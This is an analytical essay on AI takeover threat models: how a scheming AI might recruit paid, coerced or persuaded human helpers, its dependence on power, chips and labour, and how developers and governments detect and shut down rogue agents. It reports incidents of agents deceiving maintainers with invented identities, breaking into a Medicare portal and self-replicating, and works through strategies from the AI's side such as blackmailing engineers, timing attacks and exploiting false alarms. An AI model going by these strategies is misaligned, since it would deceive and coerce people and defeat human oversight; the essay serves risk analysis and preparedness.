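The easiest helpers to find are people who think they are doing something ordinary. A courier will carry a sealed box and a machine shop will make a metal part without asking what it is for. But people who don't know the purpose of a job don't know which details matter. A courier who doesn't know that the box contains a sample that must stay frozen may leave it in a warm van over lunch. He also has no reason to keep quiet about anything that seems odd.

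In July 2026, an AI agent tried to deceive someone whose job was to be suspicious. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which seven models attempted hacking challenges on simulated networks, with access to the real internet and the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

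In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer has to approve it. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several people and used them to pressure one maintainer to accept its change. When somebody challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the change. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it on an isolated system, where it couldn't do any damage.

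AISI found no evidence of real harm, though it says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. The agent was trying to complete its challenge, not to take control from humans, and AISI doesn't yet know when it recognised that the people were real. Nobody had told it whether or not to deceive people. It failed against a person who routinely checks code before approving it, but couriers and machine shops have no equivalent routine for checking a customer's intentions.

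### Paid helpers

An AI with money can hire people. RentAHuman.ai, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise jobs for humans. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 listings publicly visible on February 20. Of these, 99 (32.7%) came through channels meant for software instead of the ordinary web page. The number posted by AIs could be higher or lower, because people can use the software channels and an AI agent can operate a web page. Workers couldn't tell which listings came from AIs, since the site described the employer as human in 300 of the 303.

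One advertised job was to hand a particular item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another series of jobs involved phoning an organisation and sending the answers to an address where a program could collect them. Some were plainly dishonest, such as creating email accounts in bulk or sitting job interviews under someone else's name.

The median listing paid $25 per worker. The study's abstract calls this the price of misuse, but the figure covers all the listings except two jokes. The medians for the six kinds of misuse that Mehta and Deshkumar identified ranged from $1 for social media manipulation to $60 an hour for impersonation.

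Mehta and Deshkumar also tested seven simple screening rules, such as flagging any listing that moved the conversation to another app. The rules flagged 52 listings (17.2%), only one of them wrongly. This was an easy test, because they wrote the rules after labelling the same listings. Their totals also conflict, since their six categories of misuse contain at most 35 listings but they counted 51 abusive ones in the test. The rules rely on obvious signs of fraud, which a scheming AI that wanted a parcel delivered could avoid giving.

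The site claimed 539,000 registered workers, but very few had found work there. Employers had filled 295 of the 12,049 places offered in the 303 listings, about 2.4% (a table in the same study gives 0.8%). Nearly two-thirds of the filled places came from nine listings, mostly for social media engagement. This count may leave out some people who did work. For example, one researcher followed an Instagram page as a listing asked and sent proof, but the employer never accepted the application or paid. The site was also a poor source of physical labour, because about 92% of the listings allowed remote work.

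Hired helpers can take the money and do nothing. The AI could pay only on delivery, but then it might need to hire someone else to check the work. Helpers may also sell what they know, so a person who will do a suspicious job for $25 might report it for $50.

### Threatened helpers

An AI that could read a company's email would probably find things that employees wanted to hide. It could use them to blackmail an engineer into doing something he wouldn't do for a small payment, such as copying a set of model weights. Each crime he committed for the AI would then give it more to threaten him with.

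But a blackmail victim also wants to escape, and each new demand makes confessing look better. Once the AI publishes his secret, it has no hold over him. Even if he thinks the blackmailer is a human criminal, he can ruin the plan by telling his employer, who will change his passwords either way.

### Persuaded helpers

A helper who believes in the cause needs no payment and wants the plan to work. The best evidence on how well AI persuades people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), which reports four experiments on 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who argued for the position, and then rated their agreement again. The chats typically lasted about 14 minutes, and participants weren't told whether they were talking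 to an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with the control chat. The AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

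The debaters still lost after the researchers let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, which cut its messages from 294 words to about 55. The AI seems to persuade people by giving them a large amount of information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

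In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They first talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. The canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person than the control chat, and the AI raised 21.3 pence more.

Giving pennies to a well-known charity is very different from stealing an AI's weights for a stranger. The participants had agreed to chat, risked nothing and did nothing wrong. An engineer who stole weights could lose his job or go to prison, and he has friends and colleagues to consult first. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people the listener already knows and trusts.

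The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision about donating. An AI that needed someone's help for a year would have to keep persuading them, and the experiments didn't test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

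However, an AI doesn't have to persuade the average person. It may need only one engineer out of thousands, and some people betray their side out of conviction without any help from an AI. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union because he believed in communism. The AI would have to find such a person without alarming the others. If it approaches 1,000 engineers, and 1 in 1,000 agrees while 1 in 100 reports the approach, it should expect one recruit and ten reports. It would do better to befriend a few promising people over several months, beginning with harmless favours. Experiments in which strangers talk for 14 minutes don't measure how well that would work.

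### Allies who expect a share

Some people might help an AI because they expect to gain from its victory. A general might want to be president, or a government might want to defeat a rival. Such allies could provide troops, factories and legal authority.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write *AI 2027*, uses history to dispute the view that an AI would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. In his 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, which recaps an argument from his earlier blog post, he points to three men who each began with a tiny fraction of their opponents' resources. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec Empire, Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca Empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Cortés set out with 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, according to *Spanish Conquest in the New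 World*, part of a Macmillan history textbook.

Kokotajlo doesn't think better weapons are enough to explain this. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment, and the training to use it, could have conquered Mexico. He guesses that experience of earlier conquests had also made the Europeans better at strategy and diplomacy, including winning local allies and judging when they could get away with breaking a promise. Kokotajlo therefore imagines a war between humans and other humans who have AI advisers. The side with the advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers. This would require an AI to be about as cunning relative to its enemies as Cortés was relative to his.

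Many historians attribute much of the conquistadors' success to disease. Smallpox killed thousands of people in the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, in 1521. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* says this helped Cortés take the city as much as military resources and strategy did. Kokotajlo replies that disease had no part in Afonso's success, and that even if it reduced the Aztecs' and Incas' strength by nine-tenths, the invaders still beat a far larger power. Critics answer that a society that loses most of its people and leaders may lose nearly all its ability to fight, and that Afonso took trading ports, not whole civilisations. Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but dropped this qualification after reading three history books.

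The Spaniards also had a great deal of local help. Cortés took Tenochtitlán after a three-month siege "with new Indian allies" (Christianity Today, *Hernando Cortés*). These allies numbered in the tens of thousands, and many were Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs. Because Cortés's 600 men did not defeat the empire alone, the conquest is weaker evidence for what a small force can do by itself, but better evidence for what it can do with collaborators. An AI trying to copy Cortés would need to find a human faction that already had an army and a grievance, as the Tlaxcalans did.

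Kokotajlo denies that he picked only the successes, pointing out that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. But other expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four reached Mexico.

An ally who helps an AI in return for a share of the gains must trust the AI to deliver it. At the Battle of Plassey in 1757, Mir Jafar, a commander in the army of the Nawab of Bengal, held back his troops because the East India Company had promised him the throne. The Company made him Nawab but removed him three years later. An AI's ally would have even less protection, because nobody could enforce the bargain once the AI had won. He might therefore insist on holding an off-switch, or betray the AI if a government offered him a safer reward. If he thought he was using the AI for his own coup, he might refuse to hand over power.

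### How conspiracies leak

The more people know about a plan, the more likely it is that someone will reveal it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled this to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the Moon landings. Suppose N people know a secret, each has a probability p of exposing it in any year, whether by accident or on purpose, and a single leak is enough. The chance that the secret comes out within t years is then

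L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

The term 1 − (1 − p)^N is the chance that at least one of the N people leaks in a given year. Grimes treats it as the average number of leaks per year and assumes leaks occur at random moments.

He estimated p from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance of internet users, the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence, and the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left black men with syphilis untreated. His lowest estimate, from the surveillance case, is about 4 in a million. It assumes that all 30,000 of the agency's staff knew the secret, so it probably overstates how well people keep secrets. At that rate, a secret kept by 2,521 people would have a 5% chance of being exposed within five years. At the rate he estimated from the FBI case, 60 times higher, the chance would be 90%.

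Grimes also applied the formula to secrets whose keepers gradually die, and there he made a mistake. If N changes over time, the risk has to be added up moment by moment. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, therefore replaced the formula with

L(t) = 1 − e^(−∫₀ᵗ (1 − (1 − p)^N(s)) ds)

The original version let the chance of exposure fall as conspirators died, which is impossible because a secret that has come out can't become secret again. The correction also raised the number of people at which a one-off conspiracy of this kind passes a 5% chance of exposure. Grimes had put it at about 650, and he now gave 1,328 for a ten-year period. The results for groups of constant size, including the figure of 2,521 people, stayed the same.

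The formula still gives odd results for very large groups because it caps the average number of leaks at one per unit of time. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, measures time in weeks and finds that a secret shared by 2.1 million telecoms employees would have an even chance of coming out within five weeks. With time in years, the same formula gives 36 weeks. The choice of unit hardly matters for a few thousand people.

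The estimates of p are more doubtful. One critic in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) calls the values "completely unsupportable". Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that nobody can count the secrets that never came out, so we can't tell what share of conspiracies fail. Grimes concedes that using exposed cases might make p too high, but he thinks his other assumptions more than compensate. Hagen also notes, following the philosopher David Coady, that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they achieve their purpose.

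That last point helps a scheming AI. If the 2,521 people had to keep the secret for a month instead of five years, the chance of exposure would fall from 5% to under 0.1%. At the higher rate, it would fall from 90% to about 4%.

The model is only an analogy, and none of its three cases resembles a takeover. People who would keep quiet about illegal surveillance might rush to report a plot against humanity. But an AI that could read its helpers' messages might stop a leak before it spread. Grimes also assumes that one leak is fatal, but a person who claims that an AI is plotting to seize power may not be believed.

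### Whether unwitting helpers avoid the problem

Grimes counts only people who know about the deception, so an AI could employ thousands of unwitting couriers, machinists and office workers without increasing N. But his formula leaves out discovery by outsiders, and these workers are outsiders who hold some of the evidence.

If an AI uses 200 unwitting helpers and each has a 1% chance of reporting something odd, the chance of at least one report is 87%. Most reports would reveal little. A courier who complains about a strange parcel, for example, knows only about the parcel. If investigators can trace 1 report in 50 back to the AI, their chance of finding the AI is about 4%. The AI could reduce the risk from each helper by splitting the work into smaller and more innocent pieces, but it would then need more helpers, and the pieces would be less likely to fit together.

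Some jobs can't be disguised from the people doing them. A trained biologist may well recognise the virus she is growing, and a general leading a coup would know what he was doing. An AI might collect money, servers and equipment through people who suspected nothing, but then have to tell someone its plans when it needed soldiers.

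## Dependence on power, chips and human labour

An AI would depend on millions of people it had never approached, however many helpers it recruited. These people run power stations, repair servers, make chips and mine the raw materials. If they all stopped working, the AI would stop too, anywhere from a few hours to many years later.

### Power and cooling

Electricity would fail first. Una, a power engineer who answered questions for the column The Straight Dope, worked out what would happen if zombies suddenly overran North America. At a coal plant, operators have to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours on average, and someone has to push more coal onto the conveyor within about a day. Hydroelectric plants need much less attention. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) adds figures for backup generators and for microgrids, small local networks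 that can run on their own solar panels and batteries.

| Source of electricity | Rough time it would run without people | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Coal plant | 12–18 hours | Una |
| Combined-cycle gas plant | 1–2 days | Una |
| Simple gas turbine | 1–3 days, until the pipeline loses pressure | Una |
| Nuclear plant | A few days to a week | Una |
| Hydroelectric plant | Days or weeks | Una |
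| Backup diesel generator | 1–2 days | National Geographic |
| Microgrid with solar or wind power and batteries | Days, weeks or possibly years | National Geographic |

Most of these plants share a grid, so the failure of some would bring down others. In the blackout of August 2003, more than 265 power plants shut down within a few hours, even though operators were working to contain the damage. Una guesses that without operators, most of the United States and Canada would lose power within 24 hours. Coal supplied about half of US electricity at the time, so the exact number of hours may have changed since.

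A dead grid would be hard to restart. According to *Talking After Lights Out* (2021), a full restart after a cyberattack could take days or weeks, even with people to do the work. The grid can't operate without a communications network, and the network needs electricity.

An AI that prepared could last much longer. Una also considers a slower catastrophe, in which operators have time to cut off most customers and split the grid into independent islands. Nuclear plants could then run for perhaps a year or more before they needed new fuel, and coal plants could make a normal stockpile last six months. An AI could plan for the same measures, and there would be little other demand for power if everyone were dead.

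Cooling could fail even sooner than power. Data Center Dynamics reports that many firms have to cool the newest AI chips with liquid because the chips are too powerful for air cooling. Vertiv, which sells backup power for cooling systems, warns that a high-power chip can reach its temperature limit in under a second once the coolant stops moving. The chip then shuts itself down to prevent damage. An AI could move its work to another data centre if the failure were local, but not if every data centre had lost power.

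### Chips and the industry behind them

Most AI runs on graphics chips, or GPUs, which would outlast the grid by years. The research group AI Impacts estimates that they last about 5 to 7 years. Fortune (2026) reports a lower figure of about three years, but that is how long AI hardware earns more than it costs. A company may scrap a working chip because a newer one does more with the same electricity, whereas an AI that could get no new chips would keep using the old ones.

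The physical evidence suggests that chips may last longer than 5 to 7 years if they stay cool. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* cites Google's statement that it has eight-year-old AI chips running at full capacity. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) found that the reliability of Titan's 18,688 GPUs depended on how well the machine removed heat. As Goedecke reads the results, more than 90% of the GPUs in the coolest positions survived six years. But technicians had to rework Titan's GPU assemblies or circuit boards three times, and the AI would lose that kind of help.

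If a fraction f of the chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the share still working after t years is

(1 − f)^t

SpaceDaily reports that a Meta study found an annual chip failure rate of 9%. At that rate, 62% of chips would still work after five years, 52% after seven and 6% after thirty. Failure rates change as chips age, so the last figure is especially rough.

Chips are only one part of a server. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failures at a rate of 2–5% a month, many of which the manufacturer had to repair. If each failure permanently disabled a server, 5–30% of the servers would still work after five years. Robots could keep more of them running by using parts from dead machines, and they wouldn't have to work quickly. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a study of data centres in space, calculates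 that equipment would be available 97.5% of the time even if each repair took 90 days. The study assigns routine maintenance to robots but leaves a possible role for people in handling unexpected failures, including those of the robots.

To replace its chips, an AI would need mines, refineries and factories. Cotra writes that robots would have to dig up very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers with lithography machines, and build the buildings and power plants for the finished chips. AI Impacts points out that only a few companies can do each step, and that much of what their engineers know isn't written down. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that output in every major sector of the economy would fall to zero if people stopped working.

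### Whether killing everyone would be suicide

Yudkowsky compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts replies that "Murdering all humans is suicide" for an AI starting from a society like ours, because it would have killed the people who run the power grid and make its chips.

A sufficiently clever AI might work out how to do all those jobs itself. But AI Impacts argues that it couldn't be confident of this without practice, and would be risking its future on untested skills. Good robot hands wouldn't be enough, since most people have good hands but can't make a computer chip. The AI could test its skills first, but people would notice an AI making semiconductors much more easily than one lying about its goals. It could also persuade or enslave the workers it needed, though they are numerous and live all over the world.

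The argument assumes that the AI cares about the distant future. An AI that didn't might destroy itself along with everyone else, as some murderers do, but it would also have less reason to seek power. One reader objected that the post leaves out obvious partial solutions, such as stockpiling chips and fuel, because it was written without a serious attempt to solve the AI's problems from the AI's point of view.

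Yudkowsky and Soares answer this kind of argument in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, from If Anyone Builds It. They guess that a superintelligence could start with human infrastructure and rely on it while it developed something better. It could use existing robots to build better robot factories, or existing laboratories to develop its own biotechnology, until it no longer needed humans.

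In this reply, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the AI would need people at first, and in their story Sable keeps people alive for that reason. But they reject the idea that it would need them for long, and their confidence about that depends on the same view of intelligence that Lee and Grace dispute.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes goes further and argues that an AI could survive even if every human died at once. He imagines an AI as clever as John von Neumann that has one chip, one solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres, and each working set runs another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from scavenged parts and repair one another. Solar panels can last 30 years, so the AI could take its time learning to make chips. It could also use a simpler method than today's factories. Electron beams can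 draw finer patterns than the best current machines, but too slowly for any company to use them for mass production. An AI with no competitors could make up for the slow speed by filling enormous warehouses with electron-beam machines.

A critic objected that the robots, solar panels and chips all come from modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it. When Byrnes asked what exactly would break, the critic, who had been thinking of an AI that needed the grid, conceded that one with its own solar power could rebuild, though slowly and painfully. The critic still expected the first dangerous AIs to need far more computing power than Byrnes assumes.

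The plan depends heavily on how many chips one copy of the AI needs. Suppose a chip draws 700 watts and a solar panel averages 70 watts over day and night. A copy that runs on one chip then needs ten panels and some batteries, which two robots might manage. A copy that runs on 1,000 chips needs 10,000 panels and fast connections between the chips. The robots also have to build replacements faster than they wear out. Their number grows if each robot builds two others before it breaks, but if each builds only half of one on average, they eventually disappear, even if the AI directs them well.

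### When AI could do without people

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes a test for when this dependence ends. AIs are self-sufficient if they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. To do that, they would eventually have to find new sources of materials and energy as the old ones ran out.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 discussion with Timothy Lee in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra says self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

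Much of the gap comes from their different views of what is wrong with today's robots. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra suspects that their main weakness is poor brains, which AI progress could fix quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate. Human hands are full of touch sensors, and a human body can work for decades, whereas a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or more robots, even after someone builds a good one.

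The number of robots in service depends as much on how long each one lasts as on how many are made. Suppose companies make 10,000 robots this year and double their output every year. In ten years, they will be making about 10 million a year. About 20 million will then be in service if each robot lasts a decade, but only about 200,000 if each lasts a week.

Lee also points to Starship's small delivery robots. Six years earlier, he had written that they seemed about to be everywhere, but they still aren't, even though the company has grown a great deal since. He expects firms to automate 95–99% of a job with cheap specialised machines and hire a person for the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot or repairing it. Cotra agrees that almost fully automated factories still need someone to pick things up and put them down, but she expects general-purpose robots to take over such tasks.

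Lee and Cotra also disagree about unwritten knowledge. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this work because it is profitable, and that very capable AIs could learn the rest by trial and error. She also says a superintelligence might skip robots and invent tiny self-replicating machines, though Lee thinks that inventing them might take decades.

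Nobody has measured how far AIs are from being able to do without human labour. Cotra guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people, and would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track that number. Lee says a rapid rise in the number of cheap, reliable humanoid robots would persuade him he was wrong.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

AI is unlikely to become self-sufficient all at once. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes three thresholds for any industry. AI reaches adequacy when it can produce anything at all without people, parity when removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people would, and supremacy when removing the people would increase output. AI has already reached supremacy in chess, where a human partner only slows the computer down.

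Suppose people and AIs together make 100 chips a day, and people alone would make 40. The AIs have reached adequacy if they could make one chip a day without people. They reach parity at 41, which is more than people would make alone, and supremacy at 101, which is more than people and AIs make together.

Adequacy could be enough for AIs to survive on a small scale. If 9% of chips fail each year, an automated industry that makes 100,000 a year can keep about 1.1 million running. An AI population that used 10 million chips would shrink to that level and then hold steady. To meet Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency, the industry would also have to grow.

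Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that and supremacy within another year. Chip, power and robot production would follow as AIs gained enough machines to operate. She thinks that by the time AI reached supremacy in production, every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AIs could trivially take over if they wanted to. People might not notice the earlier thresholds, because nobody would hand an industry to AIs that could only just run it.

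### Ruling people instead of replacing them

An AI that depends on human labour has a strong reason not to kill everyone quickly, but this dependence is a much weaker obstacle to taking control. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly rule the world while people still did essential physical work. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* similarly argues that an AI would need robots to rule a world without humans, but not to enslave humans.

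Lee can imagine people wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do. He thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could replace them. It would take tens of millions of workers, though, and he hopes they would refuse. Clark describes a sensor glove that a rogue AI might pay people to wear. The AI could correct their movements as they worked and collect data, which it might use to train robots to replace them.

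Until an AI could replace its human workers, they could strike. Some would be hard to replace, including experienced grid operators, whose skills *Data-driven Operation of the Resilient Electric Grid* (2020) emphasises. If a strike could still bring the AI down, its takeover would not yet have succeeded in the sense used here. But a strike that stopped the power would also stop the water supply, and an expert quoted by National Geographic considers the loss of water the most immediate danger to life in a long blackout. An AI with one hydroelectric plant could switch off most of its copies and wait for the strike to end.

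The workers' bargaining power also depends on how many of them the AI needs. Tens of millions of people could be difficult to control. Cotra notes that if the AI needed only a few thousand, coerced people or willing defectors might be enough.

### A longer attempt or a later one

An AI that attacks before it is self-sufficient has to keep control of people while it builds what it lacks. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios* describes one way to do this. The AI secretly takes over a single country through human puppets, builds robots that build more robots, and attacks the rest of the world only when it no longer needs anyone. The essay's guess is that this construction might take about a year, with chip factories the hardest part. The essay also lists two problems with the plan. An economy of the necessary size would be hard to hide, and other countries could attack the AI before it was ready.

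Each extra month gives people another chance to discover the plan or cut the power. If they have a 5% chance of stopping the AI each month, it has a 54% chance of lasting a year and a 5% chance of lasting five years. That monthly chance would probably fall as the AI grew stronger. If it halved every year, the AI would have a 31% chance of lasting five years.

A scheming AI could avoid most of this risk by letting companies automate production first. Cotra expects AI companies, chip makers and their suppliers to race to do so, because it would make production faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years once AIs were capable enough. Lee is less sure that automating chip factories would pay off as much, because he thinks machines already do most of the routine work there and expertise may be the scarce resource.

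People could also keep doing Lee's last 1% of the work for a long time if they remained cheaper than robots for those tasks. Automating 99% of the work would reduce a workforce of 30 million to 300,000 if production stayed the same, but companies might expand production instead and keep hiring. Companies that automate only for profit may therefore leave AI dependent on many people, though each would do a smaller share of the work.

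If companies did automate the whole supply chain, the AI would gain evidence about whether it could sustain itself, as well as the machines to do so. AI Impacts argues that an AI would have to test this, and that people would notice the test. But a company that ran automated mines and factories for several years would be conducting that test openly, and would probably regard a good result as a commercial success.

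## Detecting and shutting down an attempt

People can cut an AI's power or refuse to work for it only if they know it is attacking them. They have to notice that something is wrong, recognise that an AI is behind it, find the computers it runs on and stop it there. If they fail at any of these steps, or take too long, the AI gains time to become stronger.

### Noticing that something is wrong

The developer has the best chance of noticing an attempt first, because it can see what its models do. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) finds that detection depends on developers' tests before release and monitoring afterwards, with few independent checks. A model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. If a developer has published a model's weights, other people can run and modify it with little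 oversight.

Even a developer that records everything has to find a few dangerous runs among a huge number of harmless ones. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI searched the records of billions of training and test runs for misbehaviour. Suppose an automatic alarm goes off wrongly in one run in a million. A billion runs would produce 1,000 false alarms, and if each took an hour to check, 25 people would need a full working week. If one run was a real takeover attempt and also set off the alarm, each alarm would have about a 0.1% chance of being the real one. Making the alarm less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but also make it more likely to miss the attempt.

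### How long it took in Australia

That search turned up a break-in that nobody had noticed for almost two months. OpenAI had asked an agent to research Australia's public spending on medicine. When the agent couldn't get some of the data, on 18 June 2026, US time, it broke into an old statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and read files that weren't public.

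Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The dates below are Australian.

| Event | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the breach internally | by 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
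| The agency's security staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the flaw | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | about 19 September | 92 |

More than half of the 92 days passed before OpenAI found the breach, and it took another 29 days to tell the government. OpenAI spent those 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. It emailed the report to a mailbox for security tips from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours until the agency's daily check. The government's own systems had not detected the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted investigators to find out why.

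Delays like these could matter a great deal if an escaped AI were copying itself. If it had started with one copy on 19 June and doubled every week, there would have been about 210 copies when OpenAI recorded the breach, 3,700 when it sent the email and 9,000 when the prime minister's office found out.

But the Medicare agent was looking for statistics, so the case is weak evidence about how people would handle a takeover attempt. They might react much faster. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that a minister called the impact "relatively minor", and officials who thought an AI was seizing the power grid would presumably not wait for a daily mailbox check. On the other hand, a takeover attempt might be harder to discover. OpenAI could find the breach because it had the agent's records, and it wouldn't have records of an AI running on someone else's computers.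 A schemer would also have more reason to cover its tracks. The case does show that an AI can break into a government system without the government noticing for nearly three months, at least when nothing stops working.

### Recognising an AI as the cause

A government that notices an attack may still not know who is attacking. In the RAND exercises described earlier, the imaginary cyberattack killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players, who included current and former senior officials, said that if China was responsible, the United States should treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they said, the United States should quickly work with China to lock down networks. It could hardly do both, and after a week of not knowing who was responsible, it could be too late to do either well.

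The players found some measures that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as protecting critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised and preparing to disable dangerous robots. But Smith and colleagues report that uncertainty about further attacks pushed players towards more aggressive responses.

Much of the evidence about who is responsible would be privately held. The players noted that the government would need information from the owners of the affected networks, and perhaps help from AI companies, which have most of the expertise. Hugging Face had the same problem in July 2026, when it could tell that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was.

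Officials also have to decide that the incident is an emergency. Somani and colleagues find no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. In the Medicare case, OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" by email, and the agency's staff handled it as one.

### An AI on its developer's computers

Stopping an AI is simplest while it runs only on its developer's computers, because the company knows where it is. The company can switch the model off on the mere suspicion that it is scheming and investigate afterwards. If the model runs in several data centres, the company can still order all of them to shut it down.

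Someone has to be willing to order the shutdown. Suppose switching a model off for a day costs a company $20 million, and an unstopped takeover attempt would cost it everything it has, say $100 billion. The company should switch the model off whenever it thinks the chance of such an attempt is above 0.02%. Each alert from the alarm described above has a 0.1% chance of being real, so the company should switch the model off every time. But it would get about 1,000 false alarms for each real attempt, and stopping for all of them would cost $20 billion. Most companies would probably leave the model running while they investigated, which gives a schemer time to act. OpenAI's security staff made a similar choice in June 2026, when they found its agents' message board and let the test continue.

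Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write down in advance who must be told and what must happen, and practise the plan. Stopping the model automatically after certain alarms would save time, but false alarms would also stop it. Stopping the model could become more disruptive as customers came to depend on it. A company might hesitate much longer to stop a model that hospitals used to run their wards than one that people used to write emails.

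A shutdown can also fail if the AI controls the equipment needed to carry it out. In RAND's exercises, some players suggested building physical off-switches into robots and similar machines, because a compromised machine might not respond to a command sent over the network. They thought the US government could do little to shut down such machines itself and would need help from the companies that make them, including foreign ones. Others worried that putting off-switches in many products would create security and civil-rights problems.

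### Copies on many machines

An AI that has spread beyond its developer's computers no longer has a single operator who can switch it off. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR examined whether future AI agents could obtain a model's weights, acquire computing power and multiply until the authorities can't easily get rid of them. They found no decisive barrier to this.

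Tests since then have measured some of the necessary skills. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. These were simplified tests in controlled environments. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers. AISI also had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

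The models have improved since AISI reached that judgement. In May 2026, Palisade Research, an American research group, reported that AI agents had broken into other computers, copied a model's weights onto them and started running the copies, which then attacked further machines. The success rate rose from 6% to 81% in a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) explains that shutting down one infected computer would achieve little if the AI already had working copies elsewhere.

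Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, thinks we are rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly is more doubtful. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, he compares many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and says the results might look much less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring. His objection makes the 81% figure a poor estimate of how often an AI would succeed against defenders who were watching, but it is less reassuring about unmonitored computers, which an AI could choose instead.

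Large models are harder to hide than ordinary computer viruses. A model that needs a rack of specialised chips can't run on a stolen laptop, and the rack's owner would probably notice if it stopped doing other work. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments keep track of computing resources, which would help investigators decide where to look.

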